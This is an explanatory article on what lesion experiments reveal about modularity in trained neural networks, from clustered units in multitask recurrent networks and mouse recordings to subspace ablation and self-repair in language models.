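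The response periods of three tasks had motifs of their own. One task was RT Anti. The other two require comparing exact directions, and the network responds in one if the directions are the same and in the other if they are opposite. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that these computations differ too much from the rest for the network to reuse motifs from other tasks. Mostly the same tasks stood out in networks with other settings. Whether a process is shared therefore depends partly on which other tasks are in the training set.

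### Six lesions

To test their explanation, Driscoll and colleagues lesioned clusters in a network of 128 units and located its fixed points again after each lesion. For each of the six examples they present, they compared the dynamics when the network needed the process and when it did not. The table uses the names of the corresponding tasks in Yang and colleagues' set.

| Process | Clusters disabled | Where the network needs it | Comparison |
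|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | c | Response in Delayed Go and Delayed Anti | Stimulus period in the same tasks |
| Reversal of the stimulus direction | f | Delayed Anti | Delayed Go |
| Processing the first type of stimulus | g | Delayed DM 1 | Delayed DM 2 |
| Processing the second type of stimulus | k | Delayed DM 2 | Delayed DM 1 |
| Memory of a category | t and u | Category match | Delayed DM 1 |
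| Memory of a direction | a and b | Delayed DM 1 | Category match |

The delayed-response lesion shows most clearly how the damage arises. Cluster c varies strongly during the response period of tasks in which the network responds from memory or after waiting, and disabling it harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In Delayed Go and Delayed Anti, the sequence was as follows:

1. The stimulus appears. The fixed points are almost where they were in the intact network, and the state follows almost the same path. The cluster is already disabled at this point, so its output is not needed for taking in the stimulus.
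2. The fixation input switches off, and the network should respond. In the intact network, the ring now rotates into directions that affect the output.
3. In the lesioned network, the ring hardly rotates. The fixed points stay mostly in directions that the output weights cancel out, so the network can't produce the right response.

Analysis of the dynamics suggests that the lesion disrupts the step that turns the stored direction into a response. Without that analysis, the deficit could easily be mistaken for a memory failure, because the impaired tasks are the ones with a delay.

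Disabling cluster f, by contrast, disrupted Delayed Anti but had little effect on the fixed points and the path of the state throughout Delayed Go. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, who found a cluster for the Anti tasks in their own network.

The last four rows of the table form two pairs, and each pair is a double dissociation because the tasks swap roles. For example, Category match depends on the category memory and is the comparison task for the direction memory.

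Clusters match motifs less closely than they may appear to in the table. Driscoll and colleagues had to join clusters for the two kinds of memory, which they describe as a limitation of their attempt to link clusters directly to motifs. The six lesions are also selected examples from one network. They analysed three to five networks for each experimental condition and report consistent results, but they don't claim that every cluster in every network corresponds to one motif.

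### Learning a new task from old parts

Lesions test the explanation by removing a process. Driscoll and colleagues also tested it by asking whether a network could combine existing processes to perform a new task. They trained networks on some tasks, froze almost all the connections, and then trained only the connections from a new rule input, this time for Delayed Anti. The network therefore had to learn the new task without changing the connections among its recurrent units.

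Delayed Anti needs the reversal from Anti and the memory and delayed response from Delayed Go. Networks that had learned only those two tasks learned Delayed Anti about as quickly and as well as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had learned Go and Delayed Go, neither of which requires reversing a direction, learned it more slowly and less reliably. Networks with no earlier training also learned it very slowly or failed to learn it. Each comparison used five networks.

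Networks that had not learned to reverse directions could sometimes still learn Delayed Anti this way. They developed new dynamics for the stimulus period but reused the old ones for memory. This is good evidence that the two processes can be separated, and it does not depend on how the researchers divided units into clusters.

Yang and colleagues had already found that networks learned a new task much faster after training on tasks with similar components, and that changing only the connections from the rule inputs could be enough. Driscoll and colleagues showed which dynamics the new task reuses, and repeated the experiment with other tasks left out. For the two exact-comparison tasks with unusual motifs, changing only the rule-input connections worked less well than training the whole network. RT Anti was an exception because it was easy to learn either way.

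### Spiking networks

The activity of units in these networks changes smoothly, whereas most neurons in the brain communicate through brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023), in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, tested whether clusters also form in networks of simulated spiking neurons. Each neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. A slower variable, which changes over about two seconds, builds up during firing and makes further spikes less likely. This variable also helped the network remember stimuli during delays.

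Their main network had 256 neurons and learned 12 tasks, six types with one version for each of two stimulus inputs. The tasks resemble those of Yang and colleagues but are simpler. In the Go tasks, for instance, the network must reproduce the strength of a stimulus, and in the basic decision tasks it must indicate whether the average strength is above or below 0.5.

Pugavko and colleagues clustered neurons by their average firing rate in each task, not by task variance. Neurons that fire steadily whatever the stimulus can therefore influence these clusters, although they would drop out of Yang and colleagues' analysis. Because the two studies defined clusters differently, any agreement between them should be more convincing, but disagreements are harder to interpret.

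The neurons fell into two broad groups: a larger group of weakly active neurons that took part in all the tasks to a similar degree, and a smaller group made up of distinct clusters that specialized in particular tasks. When the researchers grouped the tasks by the neurons' firing rates, each basic decision task was next to the context-dependent decision about the same input, which suggests that the network used similar processes for both.

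Pugavko and colleagues then tested each cluster in two ways, with 200 trials for each measurement. As in the earlier studies, they first disabled the cluster and left the rest of the network working, which can show that the network needs the cluster for a task. Next, they left only that cluster working, without any signals from the others, which can show whether the cluster is enough by itself.

The results were less clear-cut than those of Yang and colleagues. Some tasks depended mainly on one or a few clusters. For example, cluster 13 was especially important for the delayed Go task on the first input. But in the ordinary Go task on the same input, disabling different clusters had similar effects. A cluster could also matter much more for one version of a task than for the other, even though the versions differ only in which input carries the stimulus.

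Disabling cluster 1 harmed nearly all the tasks more than disabling any other cluster did, and cluster 1 also performed comparatively well on its own. Pugavko and colleagues conclude that it contains the neurons with the most mixed selectivity. The paper is inconsistent about the immediate-response Go task on the second input. It names cluster 1 as one of the most influential clusters for this task, but later describes it as the only task for which lesioning cluster 1 was not the most damaging.

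Cluster size may also matter. If cluster 1 comes from the large group of mixed neurons, it may contain many more neurons than the others, and removing more neurons usually does more damage. A matched random lesion, which disables the same number of randomly chosen neurons, would help separate the two explanations.

The spiking network seems to combine specialized clusters with a large shared population. This supports the idea that clusters can form in a more biologically realistic network, but the network does not reproduce the clear match between clusters and processes that Driscoll and colleagues found. Without the penalty on high firing rates during training, about half of the neurons in a larger network stayed silent. The active neurons fired mainly during either the stimulus or the response, and this division was almost the same in every task.

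### Working memory and recordings from mice

*Decoding the Enigma* trained networks on ten tasks and found clusters that specialized in different domains and functions of working memory. This is further evidence that specialized groups can form with a task set other than Yang and colleagues', although clusters alone show only that units are selective.

In all these studies, the clusters formed because the researchers trained a network to perform tasks well. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, started from the brain instead. They trained mice to compare two tones, each either high (14 kHz) or low (3 kHz), with a one-second delay between them. After another one-second delay, the mice had to lick a spout if the tones matched and not lick if they differed. The mice were right in 76% of trials.

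In this task, the mouse has to remember a tone during the first delay, but during the second it can simply remember whether to lick. Osako and colleagues recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and found that the same subspace held both kinds of information. A decoder trained to read the first tone from activity in the first delay could also read the mouse's upcoming choice from activity in the second.

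They then clustered the neurons by their responses to the four possible pairs of tones in four periods of the trial, which gave 16 numbers per neuron. They found four clusters in the prefrontal recordings. One mainly distinguished the tones while they were playing, and another distinguished the remembered tone in the first delay and the planned response in the second. The clusters again divided the neurons by process, but within a single task.

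Osako and colleagues could not switch off individual clusters in the mice. Using light to suppress activity in the whole region made the mice less accurate at nearly every stage of the trial, which shows that the region matters for the task, but not that its clusters have separate roles. To study the clusters, the researchers trained recurrent networks to reproduce both the mice's behaviour and the recorded prefrontal activity, then silenced the corresponding clusters in the networks.

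Unlike Yang and Driscoll, they silenced each cluster only during particular periods of a trial. Silencing the stimulus cluster harmed performance when a tone was playing, and silencing the memory cluster harmed it late in the delays. Neither lesion impaired performance when the cluster was not actively engaged. The effect was consistent across several simulations. Lesions limited in time show when the network depends on a cluster, which a lesion throughout the trial can't do by itself.

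Osako and colleagues also cut only the connections from the stimulus cluster to the memory cluster while the tones were playing. Performance fell, which suggests that the memory cluster receives the information it stores from the stimulus cluster during the tones. So even when two clusters have separate roles and are both intact, a network may fail a task because the signal between them is missing.

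These networks are not a fully independent test. They learned to imitate recordings that already contained clusters, so it is not surprising that they had similar ones. The lesions show how a network with this activity can work, but the mouse's brain could produce the same activity with different connections. Osako and colleagues suggest testing their prediction in animals with holographic stimulation, which uses patterned light to control chosen neurons at chosen times.

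## Why do some networks form no clusters, and are they still modular?

The lesions described so far disabled clusters, but many networks that learn the same tasks have none. Yang and colleagues found this when they trained 256 networks, one for each combination of five design choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Activation function | softplus, ReLU, tanh, rectified tanh |
| Architecture | ordinary recurrent network, gated recurrent network |
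| Starting weights | diagonal, random orthogonal |
| Penalty on large weights | none, or one of three strengths |
| Penalty on high activity | none, or one of three strengths |

ReLU turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output, like softplus's, has no upper limit. Tanh maps every input to a value between −1 and 1. Rectified tanh also levels off at 1 but replaces negative values with zero. The gated architecture adds learned signals that control how quickly each unit changes and how much of its activity reaches the others.

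Yang and colleagues counted clusters only in networks that scored at least 90% on every task. The counts ranged from 2 to 30, the minimum and maximum their method allows. More than 80% of the softplus and ReLU networks had more than five clusters, whereas about 80% of the tanh and rectified-tanh networks had two. Since two is the minimum, the networks with two probably had no real clusters. The other four design choices affected the number of clusters less than the activation function did.

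No ungated network with tanh or rectified tanh learned all twenty tasks. That excludes 64 of the 256 networks, so every tanh network in the count was gated. But among the softplus and ReLU networks, gating made much less difference than the activation function, so gating probably doesn't explain the missing clusters.

The FTV histograms of the gated tanh networks looked different too. For most pairs of tasks they had a single narrow peak, so the units took part about equally in both tasks. Even Anti and DM 1 used overlapping sets of units, whereas few units in the softplus networks varied in both. Yang and colleagues could not explain why the activation function had this effect.

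### Learning one task at a time

The order of training also matters. The networks in the sweep learned all their tasks together, whereas a laboratory animal usually learns one task before starting the next. Yang and colleagues therefore trained ReLU networks on seven tasks in sequence, with 400,000 trials for each, except that they trained two pairs of tasks together. These were DM 1 and DM 2, paired to avoid favouring either ring, and the two Context DM tasks.

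Ordinary training works badly in this situation because the weight changes that a new task requires can ruin an old one. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. To reduce it, Yang and colleagues used an existing technique that adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = c × Σₖ Ωₖ (θₖ − θ̃ₖ)²

Here θₖ is the current value of weight k, θ̃ₖ is its value at the end of the previous task, and Ωₖ estimates how much changes in that weight helped the network learn the earlier tasks. The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty, which discourages changes to important weights but leaves unimportant ones free to change.

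Without the penalty, the histogram for Context DM 1 and Context DM 2 had three strong peaks, as in the networks that learned everything together. With the penalty, it had a strong peak at zero and only small ones at the ends. Protecting the weights probably prevents the network from reorganizing its units to suit the new tasks. When Yang and colleagues allowed only some of the weights to change, the histograms were also mainly single-peaked. These networks used ReLU, so an activation function that usually produces clusters does not guarantee separate groups of units for two tasks.

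Yang and colleagues then computed the same histogram for neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had learned similar tasks. It had one broad hump, much more like the histograms of the networks with protected weights than those of the other networks. Yang and colleagues suggest that an adult brain has to balance learning a new task well against keeping what it already knows.

That is plausible, but the shape of a histogram is weak evidence about how it arose. Tanh networks have a single peak even when they learn all their tasks together. In the recordings, noise could also cause a single peak. The noise that remains after averaging over trials adds to a neuron's variance in both tasks, which pulls its FTV towards zero.

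### Two units, rotated

A network without clusters may still keep its computations separate. Suppose one unit varies only in task A and another varies only in task B, by the same amount. We can treat their activities as the coordinates of a point and rotate the point by 45 degrees. This gives two new units. The activity of one is the first unit's activity minus the second's, divided by √2, and the activity of the other is the sum of the original activities, divided by √2.

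| Unit | Activity in A | Activity in B | TV(A) | TV(B) | FTV(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | +1 |
| Original 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Rotated 1 | 0, 0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0, −0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Rotated 2 | 0, 0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0, 0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

The original units are fully specialized. After the rotation, both have an FTV of 0 and the same profile, so a clustering algorithm would put them in one group. The two tasks are still separate, though, because the rotated units move together in task A and in opposite directions in task B. Adding their activities and dividing by √2 recovers the signal for A with nothing from B, and subtracting instead of adding does the same for B.

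Lesioning either rotated unit would impair both tasks, as with the mixed memory and reversal units. An experimenter could eliminate A and leave B intact by removing the right combination of the two units' activities.

Yang and colleagues used rotation as a baseline for their histograms. They multiplied the activities of a softplus network's 256 units by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates the activity space (and may also reflect it) without changing the distances or angles between the network's states. If individual units had no special status, the histograms would have stayed the same. They changed clearly, so the division between tasks in softplus networks does follow the boundaries between units.

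In a tanh network, an FTV near zero could mean either that the network uses the same computation in both tasks or that it uses separate computations that are each spread across many units.

### Why separate computations might line up with units

Driscoll and colleagues favour the second explanation and offer a reason why tanh networks differ from softplus ones. In their account, motifs that could interfere should occupy subspaces at right angles, so that activity in one has no component in the other. These subspaces tend to line up with individual units when activity can't be negative, as with softplus, and high activity is penalised.

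Two patterns of activity are at right angles if the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. If no activity is negative, no product is negative either, so the sum can be zero only if every product is zero, which means that no unit is active in both patterns. In a tanh network, activity can be negative, so positive and negative products can cancel, and two patterns at right angles can involve all the same units.

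Non-negative units can get around this by adding a constant to their activity. Rotated unit 1 in the table has an activity of −0.71 in task B, which softplus and ReLU do not allow, but adding 0.71 to its activity in every condition would remove the negative value. It would also increase the penalty. Driscoll and colleagues penalized the squares of the activities, which sum to 0.5 for the original pair, on average across the conditions of both tasks, and to 1 for the rotated pair with the added constant. A tanh network doesn't need the constant, and without it the squares for the rotated pair also sum to 0.5. The penalty is therefore lower for private units than for rotated ones in a softplus or ReLU network, and the same for both in a tanh network.

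This explanation is probably incomplete. Rectified tanh is never negative, yet most of the rectified-tanh networks in Yang and colleagues' sweep had only the minimum of two clusters. The sweep also included networks with no penalty on activity, and the strength of that penalty mattered less than the activation function. Saturation may also matter. A unit whose activity has an upper limit can contribute only so much to a computation, which could favour spreading the computation across many units, though this is a guess.

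Some of the disagreement may also come from the use of different measures. Yang and colleagues counted clusters, while Driscoll and colleagues measured sparsity, the share of entries in the table of unit variances that fall below 15% of the maximum. A table can be sparse without dividing neatly into clusters. Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks for each of 48 combinations of settings and found sparse tables with non-negative activation functions but not with tanh.

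Driscoll and colleagues looked for hidden structure in tanh networks by comparing task periods instead of units. They correlated the list of unit variances for each task period with the list for every other period. Periods that require similar computations had similar lists in the tanh networks too, and the overall pattern of correlations was more alike among trained networks than between trained and untrained ones. They concluded that the clusters exist in tanh networks but are "simply not aligned to unit axes". They also found shared motifs for memory in networks with different activation functions.

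These correlations show that tanh networks group the task periods much as softplus networks do. They don't establish a double dissociation, which requires lesions.

A shortage of units probably doesn't explain why tasks overlap, since much larger networks also share motifs. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks share motifs because the tasks are made of shared parts, and that the way gradient descent adjusts the weights may contribute.

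### Clusters without connections

A network without clusters may still be modular, and clusters can also form when no circuit connects the units. *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints* trained a pool of units on the twenty tasks. Each unit was connected only to the network's inputs and outputs and to itself. The pool learned the tasks as well as a fully connected network did, and faster. Clustering its units by task variance gave 12 clusters.

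A self-connection with a weight near 1 lets a unit keep its activity and add new input to it, so the unit can remember a stimulus that has gone, like the single self-exciting unit in the previous section. A unit with a weight near 0 follows its current input. Training produced two groups of units, one near each value. Disabling the units with weights near 0 did no harm, but disabling those near 1 reduced performance to chance on every task except RT Go and RT Anti, which require an immediate response and no memory.

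The clusters must come from the input weights, since nothing else could coordinate the units. The researchers found that rule inputs for related tasks connected to the units with similar weights, in blocks that matched the task families. Units with similar input weights vary in similar tasks, so the algorithm groups them.

This means that a cluster alone is no evidence that its units work together, but it doesn't undermine the lesion results, which test what the outputs depend on. Yang and colleagues had separate evidence for the circuit behind the Context DM tasks because they measured the connections between the groups. The unconnected pool also suggests that the twenty tasks are easier than they look, so the researchers designed a harder set of up to 132 tasks that such a pool can't solve.

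### Removing a subspace instead of a set of units

Testing whether tanh networks are modular requires removing combinations of units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* reports such an experiment and defines a network as modular for two tasks if it has two subspaces whose removal produces a double dissociation.

The networks were ungated and used either softplus or tanh. Both kinds exceeded 95% accuracy on all 11 tasks, so ordinary tanh networks can learn this smaller set. In the main comparison, between Anti and DM 1, 30% of the units in the tanh networks were specialized for one of the two tasks, compared with 74% in the softplus networks. The mean absolute FTV was 0.39 in the tanh networks and 0.74 in the softplus networks.

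The method multiplies the list of activities h by a matrix Q:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

The new list z holds the same information in three blocks, one for Anti, one for DM 1 and one for everything else. The researchers tried three kinds of matrix, each of which includes the kinds before it as special cases:

- A permutation only changes the order of the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
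- An orthogonal matrix rotates the activity. Each entry of z can combine many units, but the blocks remain at right angles to one another.
- A linear map, in the paper's terminology, is any invertible matrix within a set limit on distortion. It can stretch and slant the space, so the blocks need not be at right angles. The limit applies to the condition number, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any direction divided by the smallest.

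Slanted axes help when two computations use directions that are neither the same nor perpendicular. If Anti varies along one direction and DM 1 along another 60 degrees away, removing everything along Anti's direction also removes part of DM 1's signal. With slanted axes, each state is the sum of an amount along Anti's direction and an amount along DM 1's, and the experimenter can set the first amount to zero without changing the second.

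The experiment then has four steps:

1. Rank the units by FTV. Assign those at one end to Anti's block and those at the other end to DM 1's block.
2. Starting from this division, adjust Q so that a simple weighted sum of Anti's block predicts the correct output in Anti, and a weighted sum of DM 1's block does so in DM 1.
3. Run the network on new trials. At every time step, compute z, set one block to zero, convert the result back into activities and let the network continue.
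4. Measure accuracy on 500 trials of each task, then repeat with the other block.

For the simplest comparison, the researchers skipped the second step and lesioned the units that the FTV ranking had selected.

They summarized the result in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max[min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0]

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy that each lesion causes in its own task, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops each causes in the other task. For example, if removing Anti's subspace lowers accuracy by 0.8 in Anti and 0.1 in DM 1, and removing DM 1's subspace lowers it by 0.6 in DM 1 and 0.2 in Anti, the index is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The index is strict because it subtracts the larger side effect from the smaller intended effect. A perfect double dissociation would score close to 1. But the index turns every negative result into zero, so a score of 0 could mean that the lesions almost produced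 a double dissociation or that they failed completely.

| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Permutation after training | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal matrix | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, lesioning whole units works well, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' results. In the tanh networks it fails completely, even though 30% of the units count as specialized, because the damage to the other task is at least as great as the weaker of the intended effects. Searching for a better set of units barely helps, but a rotation recovers a clear double dissociation in a network whose units seem mixed.

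The paper presents this as a correction of Yang and colleagues, but it overstates their claim when it says they concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure. They reported that these networks lack clusters of units, suggested studying them through the state of the whole network instead, and explicitly allowed for a network that is compositional without being clustered.

The values for the linear map are also somewhat inflated, because they are the highest scores across all the block sizes and distortion limits the researchers tried. During training, the researchers saved several versions of each matrix and kept the one that scored best on a rough measure of dissociation. That measure differs from the final index, which may be why the softplus networks scored slightly lower with the linear map than with a rotation, even though every rotation is also a linear map. Even with their best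 index of 0.47, the tanh networks separate the two tasks less well than softplus networks do using only a ranking of units.

### Could the map create the separation?

A map with enough freedom might separate any two tasks, whether or not the network keeps them apart. This is less of a concern for the orthogonal result, since a rotation can't stretch or skew anything, but a 256-dimensional space has many possible rotations. The researchers ran several controls.

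One check applied the same search to pairs of tasks that share most of their computation. For DM 1 and Delayed DM 1, the best index with any linear map was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. The pair DM 1 and Context DM 1 gave almost the same results. Each task in these pairs has its own rule input, just as Anti and DM 1 do, so a difference in rule input alone is not enough for the method to find a dissociation.

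Other controls used ten tanh networks trained on a different task. In each trial, these networks received evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a context input determined which they had to report. A dissociation between motion and colour appeared with linear maps, but not with permutations or rotations.

| Lesion | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
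| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

The average index was only about 0.26, but the dissociation is stronger than that number makes it look. The networks were choosing between two answers, so guessing would still give an accuracy of 0.5, and a lesion that reduced them to guessing would lower accuracy by about 0.37.

For each of the ten maps, the researchers generated 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching but in random directions. Their index averaged 0.0009. Repeating the whole search with the correct answers shuffled gave an average of 0.01. The shuffled answers are the more demanding control because they test the search itself. Random directions in such a large space are unlikely to match the few that matter, so their low index is less surprising.

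The researchers ran these two controls on the motion and colour networks, but not on the tanh networks that had learned Anti and DM 1. For the tanh networks, the main evidence that the separation is real is that the same method failed on the overlapping task pairs. This makes it unlikely that the map created the separation, but repeating the search with shuffled answers in those networks would be an easy and useful check.

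Motion and colour each have their own subspace, but the last row of the table shows that both tasks also depend on activity outside these subspaces. Removing that activity harmed both tasks by about the same amount, so having separate subspaces doesn't mean the tasks use separate networks.

### Vision and language models

The researchers also looked for subspaces in large models that others had trained, trying to separate content from style in vision models and grammar from meaning in language models. They tested these subspaces by retrieval instead of lesioning them and measuring the models' behaviour, so the evidence is of a different kind.

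The images for the vision models combined 100 scenes with 100 artistic styles, so each image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. In Swin Base, a widely used image model, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace. Neighbours in the content subspace were about five times as likely to share its content as neighbours in the style subspace. These results come from a linear map. With a permutation, both ratios were close to 1, so no division of whole units separated content from style.

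Swin Base also passed a version of the shuffling test. When the researchers scrambled the content and style labels before training the map, the ratios stayed near 1. The method failed, as it should, to separate the exact content of a handwritten digit image from the digit's category, since the content determines the category. Most other vision models gave results similar to Swin Base's, but the ResNet family, an older design, showed weak separation with every kind of matrix. In the three language models, rotations and linear maps again separated grammar from meaning much better than permutations did.

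According to the paper's abstract, these properties dissociate "under subspace ablation" in vision and language models. The experiments don't support that wording. Retrieval measures what information a subspace contains, and the paper's discussion proposes behavioural tests as a next step.

In each of the motion and colour networks, one direction in the network's activity predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another predicted the strength of the colour evidence. Each direction accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation, but removing either one changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

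## What can a lesion prove, and what can it not?

Recording activity alone could not have shown that the motion and colour networks hardly use the directions that predict their evidence well. But a lesion supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to.

If disabling a group of units lowers performance on a task, the intact network relied on those units for that task under the test conditions. The units may still not be sufficient for the task. In Yang and colleagues' circuit, group 1 was necessary for Context DM 1 but needed group 12 to reach a decision. Testing sufficiency requires leaving only the chosen group working, as Pugavko and colleagues did.

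A drop in performance after a lesion does not show that the lesioned units compute the function in question. Disabling cluster c in Driscoll and colleagues' network appeared to cause memory loss, but the network still stored the direction. In other cases, the lesioned units may only supply a constant input that the rest of the network needs. A lesion that harms one task and spares nineteen also does not show how the same lesion would affect an untested task.

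A lesion with no measured effect is even harder to interpret. The measure may be too coarse. With Yang and colleagues' tolerance of 36°, a lesion that shifted every response 20° away from the exact target would leave accuracy at 100%. Other units may also compensate for the lesioned ones.

### Selective units and necessary units

A unit's selectivity is not a reliable guide to its importance, since a network may not need a selective unit and may depend on a unit with no task variance. Researchers first debated this at length for image classification networks. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared how selective each unit was for a class with how much the network's accuracy fell without it. Selectivity was a poor predictor of importance. In early layers, more selective units tended to matter less, and in later layers there was no relationship.

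This result depends partly on measuring accuracy over all classes together. If there are 100 equally common classes, a network can stop recognizing one entirely and its overall accuracy will fall by at most one percentage point. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit does little damage on average, but found that it often does serious damage to a few classes, the ones you would expect from what the unit is selective for. Without a unit selective for beds, for example, the network became much worse at recognizing bed-related classes.

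Lesions can only test whether a trained network uses the selectivity it has, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes, not whether a network needs selective units in the first place. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this need by penalizing class selectivity during training. They found that networks didn't need to learn class selectivity, and that it sometimes made them worse. This doesn't contradict the bed result, since a trained network may rely on selective units even if another network could do without them.

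### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose that groups A and B can each perform a task alone. Disabling either group has no effect because the other still works, but disabling both leaves the network unable to perform the task. An experimenter who lesions one group at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a small network, described in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*. They trained a state-space model with 50 hidden units, each oscillating at its own frequency without connections to the others, to pick the longest of three stimuli. Removing any single unit did not significantly harm performance. They then removed units cumulatively, testing the network on 25,000 trials at each stage. Accuracy stayed high until about 20 units were gone if they started with the fastest, but dropped immediately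 if they started with the slowest.

The slow units therefore matter as a group, although the network still works without any single one of them. Since the units don't influence one another, the remaining units can't have changed their behaviour to compensate. Several slow units probably carry overlapping information. Lu and colleagues compared only these two removal orders, and removing units in random order would show how unusual each result is.

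In a large language model, the remaining parts can respond to a lesion. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Its layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks, which are made of ordinary units. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score for every possible next token. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to a particular token's score. Its total effect is how much that score changes when researchers disable the component and let later components react.

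*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect of a lesion was smaller than the direct effect in most layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. One would expect it to be at least as large, since a lesion should also disrupt whatever depends on the missing component. The experiment used 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as the sport a certain person plays. After the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the score of the most likely token, also reduced it less. At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

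The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The effect appeared even though the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and so forces a network to cope without them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon when removing single attention heads, across several model families and on general text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the difference of 0.3 as self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

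Possibly 30% of this repair happened without any other component taking over the head's job. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If the lesion amplifies the rest by 2%, the new score is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

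Other cases look more like real backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

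To find such backups, Gong and colleagues lesion each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. Their score is the growth in its effect:

growth = effect after removing the main heads − effect in the intact model

They prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measurement of that component in the intact model, so the second lesion is essential. With the second lesion, a randomly chosen backup in GPT-2 small ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also removed the main heads while holding the known backups at their normal outputs. The preference for "Mary" then fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups carry part of the repair.

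It is less clear that backups are ever really dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two units accounted for just over half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core units gradually and measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the correct verdict. A backup that waits for a failure should contribute the same amount until the signal is nearly gone, then start to rise. Instead, most contributions followed a nearly straight line:

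contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Own and γ are constants for each part. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The contribution is then −2 in the intact model and +1 after the lesion. The part follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to start compensating for the lesion. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ a counterweight. Of the 81 units and combinations of units they tested, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights.

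Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well. Gong and colleagues' data don't rule this account out, since their backups responded more strongly as more of the main heads were removed. Lesioning the supposed backup alone could distinguish the two accounts. Performance should stay the same if the backup is dormant and improve if it is a counterweight with a negative contribution.

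On either account, a single lesion can make a component look much less important than it is. Experimenters can address this by lesioning groups together, or by making one lesion and then repeating all the others with the first still in place. In a small network, they could easily test every pair, since fifteen clusters make only 105 pairs. Pairwise tests would still miss three interchangeable clusters, because the remaining one could compensate for the other two.

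### What replaces the missing activity

A lesion replaces a unit's normal activity with another value. Yang and colleagues cut the unit's outgoing connections, which is equivalent to setting its activity to zero. If the unit's activity normally varies between 4 and 6, the rest of the network has never received a zero from it and may perform badly when it does.

The main alternatives to setting a unit's activity to zero are replacing it with the unit's average activity (mean ablation) or with its activity on another input (resample ablation). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends these because they keep the network closer to its usual activity. But they remove only information that varies across the chosen inputs.

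The inputs used to compute the replacement value therefore matter as much as the lesion method. The unit in the earlier example always has activity 1 in task A and 0 in task B. Averaging over task A alone gives a replacement of 1, so the lesion has no effect while the network performs task A. Averaging over both tasks gives 0.5, which removes the unit's information about the task. Averaging over task B alone gives 0, which may make the network behave during task A as if it were performing task B.

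Ahmad and colleagues express such replacements on the λ scale. If a unit has activity a on one statement and a′ on a matching statement with the opposite answer, replacing its activity with v gives

λ = (a + a′ − 2v) / (a′ − a)

Suppose a unit has an activity of 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false counterpart.

| Replacement | λ for the true statement | λ for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
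| None | +1 | +1 |
| Average of the two (5) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the other statement | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −5 | +5 |

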